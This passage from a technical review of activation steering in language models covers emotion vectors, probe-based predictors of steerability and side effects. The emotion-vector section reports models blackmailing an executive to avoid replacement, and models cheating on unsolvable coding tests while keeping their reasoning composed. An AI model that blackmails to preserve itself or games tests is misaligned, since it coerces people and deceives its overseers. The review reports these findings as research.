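The researchers tested steering only in Llama-3.1-8B. For each type of context, they computed a steering vector by averaging the difference between activations with and without the context, giving more weight to scenarios where it had made rule-breaking more likely. On 32 held-out scenarios, adding this vector amplified the effect of the context, while subtracting it reduced the effect to zero and then reversed it. Scores on general benchmarks fell by 1–3 points. Steering amplified the effect more than telling the model to emphasise the context did, and in two of the three cases it reduced the effect more than the corresponding instruction did.

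Sauter and Schirmer interpret this as control over the model's sensitivity to context. But the main test steers the scenario with the added context, and a vector that makes rule-breaking less likely regardless of context would give a similar result. Suppose the model breaks the rule 20% of the time without the context and 30% with it, and subtracting the vector lowers both by 15 points. Comparing the steered 15% with the unsteered 20% would make it look as if the context now has the opposite effect. But steering both versions gives 5% without the context and 15% with it, so the model is as sensitive to the context as before. This is a real concern because the weighting favours scenarios where rule-breaking increased.

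### Emotion vectors and harmful choices

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, steered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much more capable than the open models in the steering experiments above. To get a vector for each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters experiencing that emotion and averaged the activations. They subtracted the mean over all emotions from each average, then removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text. They stress that a vector for "desperate" represents the concept and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

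To test the vectors, they had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. From the choices, they calculated an Elo score for each activity, as in chess. They then added a vector only at the tokens that described half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Against a rival that started with the same score, an activity would then win about 77% of comparisons with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" vector, instead of 50%.

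The researchers steered the description of an option and not the answer, so they didn't directly push the model towards "A" or "B". This makes the result better evidence about how the model evaluates options than steering every token would. Across 35 emotions, steering had a larger effect when the emotion's activation had better predicted preferences without steering (a correlation of 0.85).

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a test in which the model manages a company's email and learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it.

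The "anger" vector increased blackmail at moderate strength. At high strength, the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A lower blackmail rate therefore doesn't always mean the model is behaving better.

The same two vectors affected cheating on programming tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly. Adding "desperate" made the model more likely to write code that passed the tests without solving the problem, and adding "calm" made this less likely. Subtracting "calm" led to more cheating and to outbursts in capital letters. With "desperate", cheating increased just as much, but the reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. So the text may give no hint of the state that the researchers had induced, unlike in the baby shark example, where a reader can find the step that goes wrong.

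*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a small case study of Gemma 3 12B, checks whether steering changes the model's behaviour merely by disrupting it. The model blackmailed the executive in 67% of unsteered runs. Steering it towards "calm" reduced this to 13%, and every response was still coherent. Steering it towards "desperate" raised the rate to 80% but made a fifth of the responses incoherent. With only 15–20 runs per condition, the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, but the increase could easily be. At twice the strength, "calm" eliminated blackmail and 73% of responses were still coherent, while four random vectors of the same size made every response incoherent.

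A difference of means between runs that ended in blackmail and runs that didn't was much less useful. A linear probe at the end of the reasoning predicted the choice with an AUROC of about 0.74, but subtracting the direction reduced blackmail only to 53–60%, a drop that could be due to chance. Removing the direction from every layer brought the rate to zero, but only because the model produced nothing but gibberish. Yet this direction and the "desperate" one have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The effect may come from the emotional part of the vector. But the researcher also added the two vectors at different layers and on different scales, and either difference could explain why only one worked.

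## Does a more linear feature steer better?

For some kinds of vector, but not all, a feature steers better the more easily a linear probe can read it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the emotion vectors that best predicted the model's preferences also changed them the most. The finding that concepts become separable and steerable at about the same stage of training also supports this link. But in Gemma 3 12B, a direction that predicted blackmail fairly well hardly affected how often the model chose it. If the link held for every kind of vector, researchers could measure linearity first and skip the steering experiments that are bound to fail.

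### Reading an answer through the output layer

The best evidence in favour comes from Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, which introduces the *Linear Accessibility Profile*. The profile scores a concept at every layer of a model, mainly with the logit lens. Each test prompt has a correct answer of one token, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of". The *logit-lens accuracy* of layer $\ell$ is the share of prompts for which the model's output layer, applied to the activation at layer $\ell$, already ranks the correct answer first:

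$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{v}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_i^{(\ell)})\big)_v = t_i\Big]$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation step, $t_i$ is the correct answer to prompt $i$, and the bracket equals 1 when the equation inside it is true. This measure needs no training.

An answer could also be present in a form that the output layer can't read. To check for this, Billa trained a small neural network to correct the activation before the output layer reads it, and called the resulting accuracy $A_{\text{mlp}}$. The *probe gap* is $A_{\text{mlp}} - A_{\text{lin}}$. (The profile also records how strongly later layers amplify a small random push.) The two accuracies define three regimes:

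| Logit lens | Neural network | Interpretation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model hasn't represented the answer yet | No steering method works |
| Low | High | The answer is present but not aligned with the output layer | Difference of means fails, other methods might work |
| High | High | The answer is aligned with the output layer | Difference of means works |

Billa describes the answers that only the neural network recovers as nonlinearly encoded. The scores don't establish this, because a different linear map might recover them too. On geography questions at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens scored 0.260, but a *tuned lens*, which adds a trained linear correction, scored 0.698.

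To test the predictions, Billa wrote 25 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, about 22 items per answer and the same four templates throughout. The steering vector was the difference of means between prompts with one answer and prompts with the other, and the effect was the rise in the target answer's probability. Across up to 24 of these families, the rank correlation between the best layer's logit-lens accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91, depending on which of five models Billa tested. Some of the results for Gemma-2-2B were:

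| Answers | Logit-lens accuracy | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| he / she | 0.495 | 0.151 |
| plant / animal | 0.489 | 0.038 |
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| solid / liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| positive / negative | 0.131 | 0.019 |
| heavy / light | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| ancient / modern | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Much of the correlation comes from families near zero on both measures. Among families with a logit-lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation stayed at 0.84 or higher in three models but fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B. Only 12 and 9 families remained in those two models, so a correlation of 0.5 could be due to chance.

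The correlation also held only when the families shared a format. Across families that differed in number of possible answers and prompt style, it was 0.18 and not statistically significant (p = 0.54). This matters for reasoning features because confidence, backtracking and altruism cannot all fit the same four templates.

There are two further reasons for caution. First, Billa measured the change in probability, which stays small for a very unlikely word even if its log-odds rise a lot. If "ancient" and "modern" are both very unlikely after a prompt, the logit lens score and the steering effect will both be close to zero, however the model represents age. The cross-model results are compatible with this, since scores from Qwen-1.5B predicted steering in Llama-8B almost as well as Llama's own scores did (0.85 against 0.91). Second, the vectors differed in length. The one for "even" and "odd"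 was only an eighth as long as the one for "Europe" and "Asia", and Billa apparently added them without rescaling.

Billa has another explanation for the failure on "even" and "odd". Applying the output layer to that vector gives more than 13,000 other tokens a higher score than "odd". Billa's explanation for "he" and "she" is less convincing. The paper reports a rise of only 0.012 for this family in one place, but 0.151 in the full table, and attributes the low figure to a starting probability of about 0.4, which it says left little room for improvement. But a probability of 0.4 leaves plenty of room, since adding 2 to the log-odds would raise it to 0.83.

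The larger limitation is that the measure can miss a feature that has its own direction but no corresponding word. Being on the right track is a plausible example. All the answers were single tokens, and a high score means that the activation is aligned with the output layer, so such a feature could score zero. The score and the steering effect also both depend on the output layer, so a high correlation between them is partly expected.

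### Trained probes and the choice of layer

Trained probes were a much worse guide to steering. For five of the families with mixed formats, Billa trained a logistic-regression probe at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. The probes classified more than 93% of activations correctly at every layer, yet adding the difference of means in the early layers had no effect. Adding it at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the probability of the next item in a sequence by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. Billa concludes that some linear classifier can nearly always separate two groups in 2,304 dimensions, so a probe's high accuracy at a layer is weak evidence that steering there will work.

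The conclusion may be right, but the probe's 93% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The target answer for sequences was "November", which was correct for only 10 of 433 prompts. If the probe had to separate the same groups as the steering vector, always predicting "not November" would have been 97.7% accurate. AUROC would have been a better measure because it doesn't reward always predicting the more common class. The probe was also useful for arithmetic, where steering at the layer chosen by the probe's results achieved 0.113 out of a possible 0.130.

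Steering at the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy, excluding the last layer, gave at least 99.6% of the best possible effect in all five families. In one demonstration, Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". With steering at layer 22, Gemma continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while the same intervention at the middle layer changed nothing. But always steering at the second-to-last layer would have achieved 79–100% of the best effect across the families, so for vectors like these, most of the benefit comes from steering at a late layer.

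### Whether the examples agree

Another approach is to look at the examples from which researchers compute the vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a large one later. For each question, Braun recorded Llama-2-7B's activation after the answer that matched the behaviour and after the one that didn't. If $\delta_i$ is the difference for question $i$ and the steering vector $s$ is the average of these differences, the *directional agreement* is their average cosine similarity:

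$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\delta_i, s)$$

It is 1 if all the differences point the same way and near 0 if they are scattered. *Separability* is how far apart the two groups lie along the steering vector. With means $m^+$ and $m^-$ and variances $v^+$ and $v^-$ after projection onto $s$, it is

$$d' = \frac{|m^+ - m^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(v^+ + v^-)}}$$

In the earlier two-coordinate example comparing a probe with the difference of means, $d'$ along the difference of means is about 1.8, which corresponds to its AUROC of 0.90.

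Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that datasets with higher agreement or separability had larger steering effects on average, and fewer examples on which the vector pushed the wrong way. Both relationships were statistically significant. Steering made the matching answer less likely on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. They also computed the vectors from seven types of prompt. Cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86, yet the vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

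*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) repeated the analysis on 38 datasets and six models with 3–14 billion parameters. Within each model, steerability had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.82 with directional agreement and 0.69 to 0.82 with a signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the squared length of $s$ divided by the total variance within the two groups. Controlling for the dataset or the layer lowered the pooled correlations slightly, to 0.65–0.68 for agreement and 0.74 for signal-to-noise.

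Part of this relationship comes from the length of the steering vector. If every difference has the same length $L$, directional agreement equals $\lVert s \rVert / L$, because differences that point in conflicting directions cancel in the average. Braun found that individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones, which corresponds to agreement of roughly 0.5 and below 0.25. The least steerable datasets therefore had much shorter vectors, and Braun used the same multiplier for every dataset, so steering had a smaller effect on them. But halving a small push shouldn't reverse its effect, so the link between agreement and the share of examples pushed the wrong way is better evidence than the link with average effect.

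Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. Low agreement alone doesn't show that such a direction is missing. Suppose the matching answer is "A" on half the questions and "B" on the rest. Each difference then has a part for the behaviour, say of length 1, and a perpendicular part for the letter, say of length 2. The sign of the letter part depends on which letter matched, so the letter parts cancel in the average and the steering vector is exactly the behaviour's direction. Agreement is only $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, even though the behaviour is perfectly linear.

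An experiment by Bhattarai and Alhanai with artificial data supports the same point. They built activations from known directions and computed the difference of means for one of them. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly with how closely the result matched the true direction (rank correlation 0.91) and only weakly with how many other features were active (−0.33). Every feature in this data was linear by construction, so a low score meant that the examples had failed to reveal the direction and that better ones would have helped. Finding better examples may be hard with real models, since none of Braun's seven prompt types consistently did better than the others.

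Braun also trained logistic regression classifiers on the activations. Even for datasets that steered badly, they found a direction along which the two groups hardly overlapped. But Braun measured the overlap on the same 1,000 activations used for training, and Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, enough for a linear classifier to separate almost any labelling of 1,000 points. The result therefore doesn't establish that a behaviour can be linearly decodable and still steer badly.

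*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives better evidence that a direction can decode a feature well but steer it poorly. It studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain text. The direction that best separated the activations steered poorly and caused refusals and repetition, while the average of four probes, each trained on one kind of conflict, steered reliably. Some features are both linearly decodable and steerable. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports this for the language a model writes in, across several model families, although removing the direction doesn't completely erase the language.

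### A readable sign of success

Correctness is a harder case because steering has to improve the model's answers, not just change them. By the end of an attempt at the ChainSearch number puzzle, a linear probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. Nwadike and colleagues then added correctness directions at the model's attention heads while it solved new problems. Without steering, the model was about 71% accurate. The table shows results from the attention-head steering tests, each on 256 problems, including the test with the most corrections.

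| Direction | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 5 | 4 |
| Vector optimised for correct answers | 5 | 3 |
| Probe weights, at all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

Reversing the sign, choosing heads at random, and moving the intervention to other parts of the model didn't help either. Steering at several points in each attempt changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

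These tests rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Steering corrected 5 of 256 answers and spoiled 4, a gain of 0.4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. The gains of 0.5–2.4 points that Sheng and colleagues got from longer reasoning would be hard to detect in a test of this size. Nwadike and colleagues also compared steering strengths on only 16 validation problems. At the rate above, steering would change about half an answer in 16, so the choice of strength was mostly guesswork.

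The model may be too small for the result to tell us much about other models. It has 3 million parameters and four layers, and it has learned a single task, so it may have no spare ability for a vector to bring out. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) provides some evidence for this reading. It describes steering six instruction-tuned models along a direction for correctness, computed from 200 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On 617 other questions, the direction-specific effect was at least 4 percentage points in every model. But an answer counted as correct if its words overlapped more with the listed correct answers than with the incorrect ones, so a change of wording could raise the score. Avoiding common misconceptions is also a different skill from finding a sequence of calculations.

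The other explanation is that the correctness feature reflects how the work is going but doesn't affect it. I find this more convincing because the right move differs from puzzle to puzzle.

Suppose the model often has to choose between multiplying and adding, and each is right half of the time. A vector that favours multiplying will correct some answers and spoil about as many. To raise accuracy on all problems, a fixed vector has to encourage something that helps on every one, such as starting a chain of thought. An average over successful attempts can't specify which numbers to combine next, because that depends on the problem.

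The timing of the signal fits this reading too. The probe is most accurate at the end, when the model has already written whether it reached the target and steering can change little. Early in the attempt, a probe may partly detect how hard the puzzle is, and moving the activation doesn't make the puzzle easier.

A useful direction may still exist even though the optimised vector failed. Its training directly rewarded correct answers, but kept the model's original search fixed and adjusted only the probability of the final expression, so training could not improve the search. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors with reinforcement learning, which lets the whole solution change, and considerably raised a larger model's accuracy on mathematics.

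Even if the model uses its correctness signal, steering might not improve its answers. Suppose a low value makes the model backtrack and try another move. Raising the value on a failing attempt would then wrongly indicate that the attempt was going well, and the model would backtrack less. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether the model uses the direction. A better test is to lower the signal and check whether the model backtracks more. Nwadike and colleagues measured backtracking and found that steering had no consistent effect on it, which is some evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

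Steering can also seem to have no effect because it helps on some examples and hurts on others. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a linear map could recover the truth perfectly from a model's activations, but in two settings small pushes along the fitted direction didn't change how often the model answered a rival truthfully. To test whether opposite effects were cancelling out, the researchers also chose the sign of each push from the true answer. This ruled out cancellation for only one of the two values of the truth label.

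### Steering what the logit lens can't read

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) mostly found answers that steering could produce but the logit lens couldn't read, the reverse of what Nadaf expected. The experiments used *function vectors*, which make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. Each vector is the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. Nadaf tested 12 tasks in six models. He counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%, and an answer as readable if the logit lens placed it among the top ten tokens more than 10% of the time at some layer.

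| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens reads the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't read it | 10 | 1 |

The contrast was most striking for capitals in the base Llama-3.1-8B model. Steering reached 88% accuracy (67% on average over eight prompt templates), while the logit lens found the capital only 5.6% of the time at its best layer.

The vectors seem to carry an instruction rather than an answer. Applying the output layer to the vectors gives mostly gibberish, even for those with an accuracy above 90%. They work best in early layers, often between layers 2 and 8, whereas answers become readable about 20 layers later. The logit lens tests whether "Paris" is readable in the unsteered model, while the vector steers the model toward naming a capital. An instruction can start a calculation whose result isn't in the activations yet, so the result need not be readable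 beforehand.

Some of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Nadaf counted steering as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, but counted the logit lens as correct only if it predicted the answer's first token immediately after the prompt. When the task was to give a word's first letter, a model could apparently score by repeating the whole word. The two measures also disagree after steering. The steered Llama model usually wrote the capital, but the logit lens predicted it at most 7.8% of the time. At the last layer, the logit lens is essentially the model's own prediction of the next token, so if these measurements included that layer, either the answer must often have come later in the text or the test checked for the wrong token. Billa had to correct an error of the latter kind in Mistral, where the code checked for a space marker instead of a digit.

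Nadaf also tried stronger decoders. A tuned lens closed only 1 of 14 gaps, using a slightly broader count of gaps. A small neural network could read the answer in 5 of the 10 original cases, so the information was present in those cases but not aligned with the output layer. Control labels were needed to detect guessing. For the colours of objects, the network placed the right answer in its top ten 82–88% of the time, but it did at least as well on shuffled labels, because there are only a few common colours. No decoder succeeded in the other five cases, but this is weak evidence that the information was absent, because each network had only about 70 distinct inputs to learn from.

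The clearest example is the colour task in the instruction-tuned Mistral model. The logit lens recovered the answer 1.2% of the time before steering and 91.8% after. The logit lens therefore works on this task once the model has computed the answer, and the steering vector evidently caused the model to compute it.

### What a decodability score can predict

These results are compatible because the researchers read different things and tried to change different things.

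| Study | What the score reads | What the vector encodes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billa | An answer, through the output layer | The same answer | That answer becomes more likely |
| Braun | A behaviour, along the steering vector | The same behaviour | The matching option becomes more likely |
| Nwadike and colleagues | Whether an attempt succeeds | Success | More answers are correct |
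| Nadaf | An answer, through the output layer | A task | The answer appears in the text |

Billa and Braun read a feature along roughly the direction they later added, and measured an output that this direction affects. Under those conditions, a higher score predicts better steering. In ChainSearch, the probe reads an outcome that depends on many different moves, and no fixed vector can supply the right move. In Nadaf's experiments, the score is for the answer but the vector is for the task, so a low score is little help in predicting whether the vector will work.

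The difference between answers and tasks also explains why Billa had to steer late and Nadaf early. An answer vector works once it lines up with the output layer, but a task vector has to be added early enough for the remaining layers to carry out the task.

This suggests that, among reasoning features, logit-lens accuracy should be most useful for conclusions, such as "yes" or a tool call, because they correspond to particular tokens. Mode and behaviours such as backtracking are more like tasks, so the logit lens could easily miss a vector that works. Researchers can use a correctness probe to decide when to stop the model, as Zhang and colleagues did, even if the probe doesn't provide a vector that makes the model answer correctly.

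Nobody appears to have tested these predictions on reasoning features. One could score a dozen such features in one model by AUROC, directional agreement and logit-lens accuracy, then add their vectors at equal length, with random vectors as controls. Measuring the effects in log-odds and separately counting the examples pushed the wrong way would avoid most of the problems with the existing correlations.

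## What limits steering with a single direction?

A steering vector that changes the intended behaviour on average can still have the opposite effect on some inputs, change other behaviours, or represent something much broader than the feature it is named after. If a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions, some interference between them is unavoidable. Subtracting some vectors also has only a weak effect, and it is uncertain how well steering transfers to reasoning models.

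### Vectors for rival ethical frameworks

Kantian deontology judges an act by the rule it follows, while act utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. A steering vector for Kantian ethics should make a model reason more like a Kantian and less like a utilitarian. Xu and Sun (2026) tested this in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*.

They gave moral dilemmas to three models with 7–9 billion parameters, once with a neutral request for a decision and reasons, and once with an instruction to apply one of the frameworks. They averaged the difference in activations between the two prompts to get a vector for each framework. They then added the vectors at layer 20 while the models responded to new dilemmas, and another model scored each response from 0 to 1 on how well it applied each framework.

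A random vector is a poor control here. Suppose both vectors raise both scores from 0.4 to 0.6, while a random vector leaves them at 0.4. Each vector looks like a success, although neither favours its own framework. The *competing-target test* uses the rival's vector as the control instead. If $Y_K(v)$ and $Y_U(v)$ are the Kantian and utilitarian scores with vector $v$ added, the specificity of the pair is

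$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[Y_U(v_U) - Y_U(v_K)\big]$$

In the example, specificity is zero. Xu and Sun set 1/12, or about 0.08, as the smallest useful value. Specificity was below that in every model, for all three ways of computing the vectors and both positive strengths. The upper confidence bounds were at most 0.05. When they put the instructions in the prompt instead, the corresponding difference was between 0.74 and 0.98.

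The vectors in this experiment were weak, at most half as long as the average difference they came from. In Qwen3.5-9B, a fifth of the pairs at the higher strength gave exactly the unsteered response. But weakness doesn't explain the whole result, because specificity was still only 0.02–0.03 at full length. At twice that length, it was 0.05 and 0.06 in two models and 0.14 in OLMo-3-7B. In OLMo-3-7B, however, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, with the Kantian vector lowering it more, and the quality of the text suffered.

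In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo's answer scored 0.83 on both the Kantian and utilitarian frameworks, because it appealed to fairness and honesty as well as to the harm to an innocent student. The Kantian instruction raised the Kantian score to 1.00 and cut the utilitarian score to 0. Most of the instruction's effect therefore came from leaving out utilitarian reasons, which a vector would also have to do to match it. The two vectors changed neither score.

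The explanation lies in what the vectors have in common. One can write them as $v_K = s + d$ and $v_U = s - d$, where $s$ is their average. If both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is $c$, then

$$\lVert s \rVert^2 = \frac{1 + c}{2}, \qquad \lVert d \rVert^2 = \frac{1 - c}{2}$$

The measured similarities were 0.85–0.90. At a similarity of 0.90, adding either vector moves the activation by 0.97 along the shared direction and by only 0.22 along the direction that separates the frameworks.

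The shared part seems to represent a request to apply some framework. It was closer to the vector for an instruction that didn't name a framework than to the vector for a paragraph of unrelated text. It isn't specific to ethics, because the part shared by the vectors for an economic and a legal perspective pointed in a similar direction (cosine similarity about 0.7). Vectors for other considerations could have the same problem. For example, an altruism vector might partly represent moral language in general, and comparing it with a fairness vector could reveal this.

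Some vectors do pass the test. The vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tone had a cosine similarity of only 0.2–0.5, and their specificity was 0.22–0.28 at twice their natural length.

One remedy is to steer along $d$ alone. Steering with $d$ at its natural length recovered about a tenth of the effect of prompting, no more than a random direction did. At four times that length, it recovered 19–43%, compared with at most 13% for a random direction, and stronger steering damaged the text. Sofroniew and colleagues used a similar remedy when they subtracted the mean over all emotions from each emotion vector, which removes whatever the emotions share.

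The instruction works much better than a fixed vector because every later token can attend to it and draw on different parts of it, while the vector adds the same thing each time. Xu and Sun replaced the activation of the last prompt token, at every layer, with the one from the run that included the instruction. This reproduced the instructed model's probabilities for the next token, but over the full response it recovered at most 2% of the effect of prompting.

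Most of these tests used only eight dilemmas, though the main comparison held up on 32. Two models' scores for how Kantian a response was correlated only weakly (0.22–0.34), but both sets of scores led to the same conclusions about the vectors.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average and still push behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. For example, if a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of the intended answer on 70% of inputs and subtracts 0.5 on the rest, its average effect is an increase of 0.55. Tan and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2024. Azizi and colleagues summarise Tan and colleagues' results as showing that contrastive activation addition pushed behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs, which is consistent with what Braun and colleagues found.

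Azizi and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. They measure how badly a vector works on an input by the loss $-\log P(\text{target})$, where the target is a token that would begin the intended kind of reply, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They then look for the directions in which the average loss curves most sharply. For a choice between two tokens, the main part of the curvature along a direction is

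$$\alpha^2\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,p(x)\,(1 - p(x))\,g(x)^2\,\big]$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of the target token on input $x$, and $g(x)$ is how much its log-odds change per unit moved along the direction. Because $g$ is squared, opposite effects don't cancel. If a direction changes the log-odds by 3 on half of the inputs and by −3 on the other half, its average effect is zero but its curvature is large.

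The remedy is to find the most sharply curved directions $e_1, \dots, e_k$, usually with $k = 15$, and subtract the vector's components along them:

$$v_{\text{clean}} = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (e_i \cdot v)\, e_i$$

Cleaning the vector takes under two minutes per layer on one graphics card and adds no computation when the model runs. The cleaned vector had a better average score than the original in all 25 conditions where the models wrote full responses. In one layer of Mistral-7B, for example, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

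Those are averages, however, so they don't show that fewer inputs moved the wrong way. Cleaning made little difference on the measure that counts such inputs, which looks only at the first token of the response. That measure is also questionable, because Azizi and colleagues count an input as moving the wrong way if the steered model gives the target token a lower probability than an opposing token. An input on which the model already preferred the opposing token would count even if steering had no effect. This may be why random vectors also "reversed" behaviour on 60–86% of inputs in most conditions, which makes the rates of 53–100% for sharply curved directions much less striking.

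The better scores could partly come from a gentler intervention. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sharply curved part was 2.6% of the vector's squared length, but removing it reduced the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models' predictions by a factor of three to four. On sycophancy, the original vector made answers less honest than no steering, and cleaning mainly reduced that harm. Lowering the steering strength might have done the same, so a fair comparison would tune the strength of each vector separately.

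Under the formula, removing high-curvature directions can also remove a useful part of the vector, because a direction that changes the log-odds by 3 on every input has the same large curvature as one that changes them by 3 on half the inputs and by −3 on the rest. In one test on sycophancy, removing five directions worked best, and removing 25 made the results worse.

### Side effects on other behaviour

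In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others. Their list of 67 behaviours includes some close to reasoning features, such as thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty. In three open models, they steered each behaviour they could reliably control, at five strengths on 96 prompts. Another model then rated every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The side effect of steering one behaviour on another is the slope of the second behaviour's rating against the steering strength.

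Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22–33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A single pattern, in which responses become more elaborate or more terse, explained about 64% of the variation. Some of these side effects are harmless, since few users would object if a more thorough model also gave deeper explanations. But steering can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, even when the vector is unrelated to safety.

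The cosine similarity between two steering vectors, which researchers often use to check for side effects, predicts those effects poorly. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best variant explained only 23%. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while steering towards A can affect B differently from how steering towards B affects A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

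This can happen because the vector used to read a behaviour can differ from the vector added to steer it. Suppose behaviours A and B have steering vectors $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0, 1)$, and reading vectors $r_A = (1, -0.5)$ and $r_B = (0.5, 1)$. Adding $v_A$ raises the reading of B by 0.5, and adding $v_B$ lowers the reading of A by 0.5. The steering vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0, which would predict no side effects.

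Ong and colleagues use this idea to forecast side effects before anyone steers the model. From ordinary, unsteered text they train a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, and a matrix $W$ that predicts activations a few layers later from those at the steering layer. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

The table shows how well several forecasts ranked the side effects of new behaviours. The ranges cover three models and two ways of holding out behaviours.

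| Forecast | Rank correlation with measured effects |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the steering vectors | 0.14–0.28 |
| Probe applied directly to the steering vector | 0.22–0.34 |
| Probe applied after the matrix $W$ | 0.27–0.39 |
| Probe applied to the real shift, after steering | 0.27–0.45 |
| Second half of the measurements | 0.79–0.91 |

Among the 10% of side effects with the largest forecasts, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecasts are useful for deciding what to test, but not accurate enough to replace testing. Using the real shift in activations instead of the predicted one helped only a little, so most of the error comes from the probes. The size of a side effect was easier to predict from how sensitive the affected behaviour is in general.

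The ratings are a weak point. A second model's ratings closely matched the first's, but blind human ratings reproduced the ordering for only four of 15 prominent behaviours.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, tried to reduce side effects instead of forecasting them. Their method, COAST, keeps the activation's length fixed and requires a given cosine similarity with the target direction. Many activations meet both conditions. COAST looks for the one that minimises

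$$(x - h)^{\top}\, \Sigma\, (x - h)$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $x$ is the steered one, and $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^{\top}$ over ordinary text. Changes in directions that the model uses heavily therefore cost more. If the average squared activation is 9 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 0.2 costs 0.36 in the first and 0.04 in the second.

In Qwen2.5-14B, this measure of damage had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on six benchmarks ($r$ below −0.9 on each). But the data points came from different steering strengths. Stronger steering increases the damage measure and usually lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the size of the intervention would show such a correlation.

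COAST improved accuracy by up to 20% over ordinary vector addition at equal steering success. Most of this gain seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed. Slerp, a simpler method that only rotates the activation towards the target direction, had an average accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of COAST's in all four models. COAST beat Slerp by 0.3–2.3 points in all four models on a set of school mathematics problems, but the set has only 100 questions.

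Nguyen and colleagues' choice of $\Sigma$ favours shifts in directions along which activations are normally small, where even a modest shift produces an unusual activation. That may be harmless if those directions don't affect later layers, as was largely the case in the testbed in *Pretty Linear Liars*. If they do, the method could reduce one kind of damage while causing another.

### More concepts than dimensions

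Some side effects would remain even with perfect vectors. Suppose a model stores three independent concepts in two dimensions, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \qquad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

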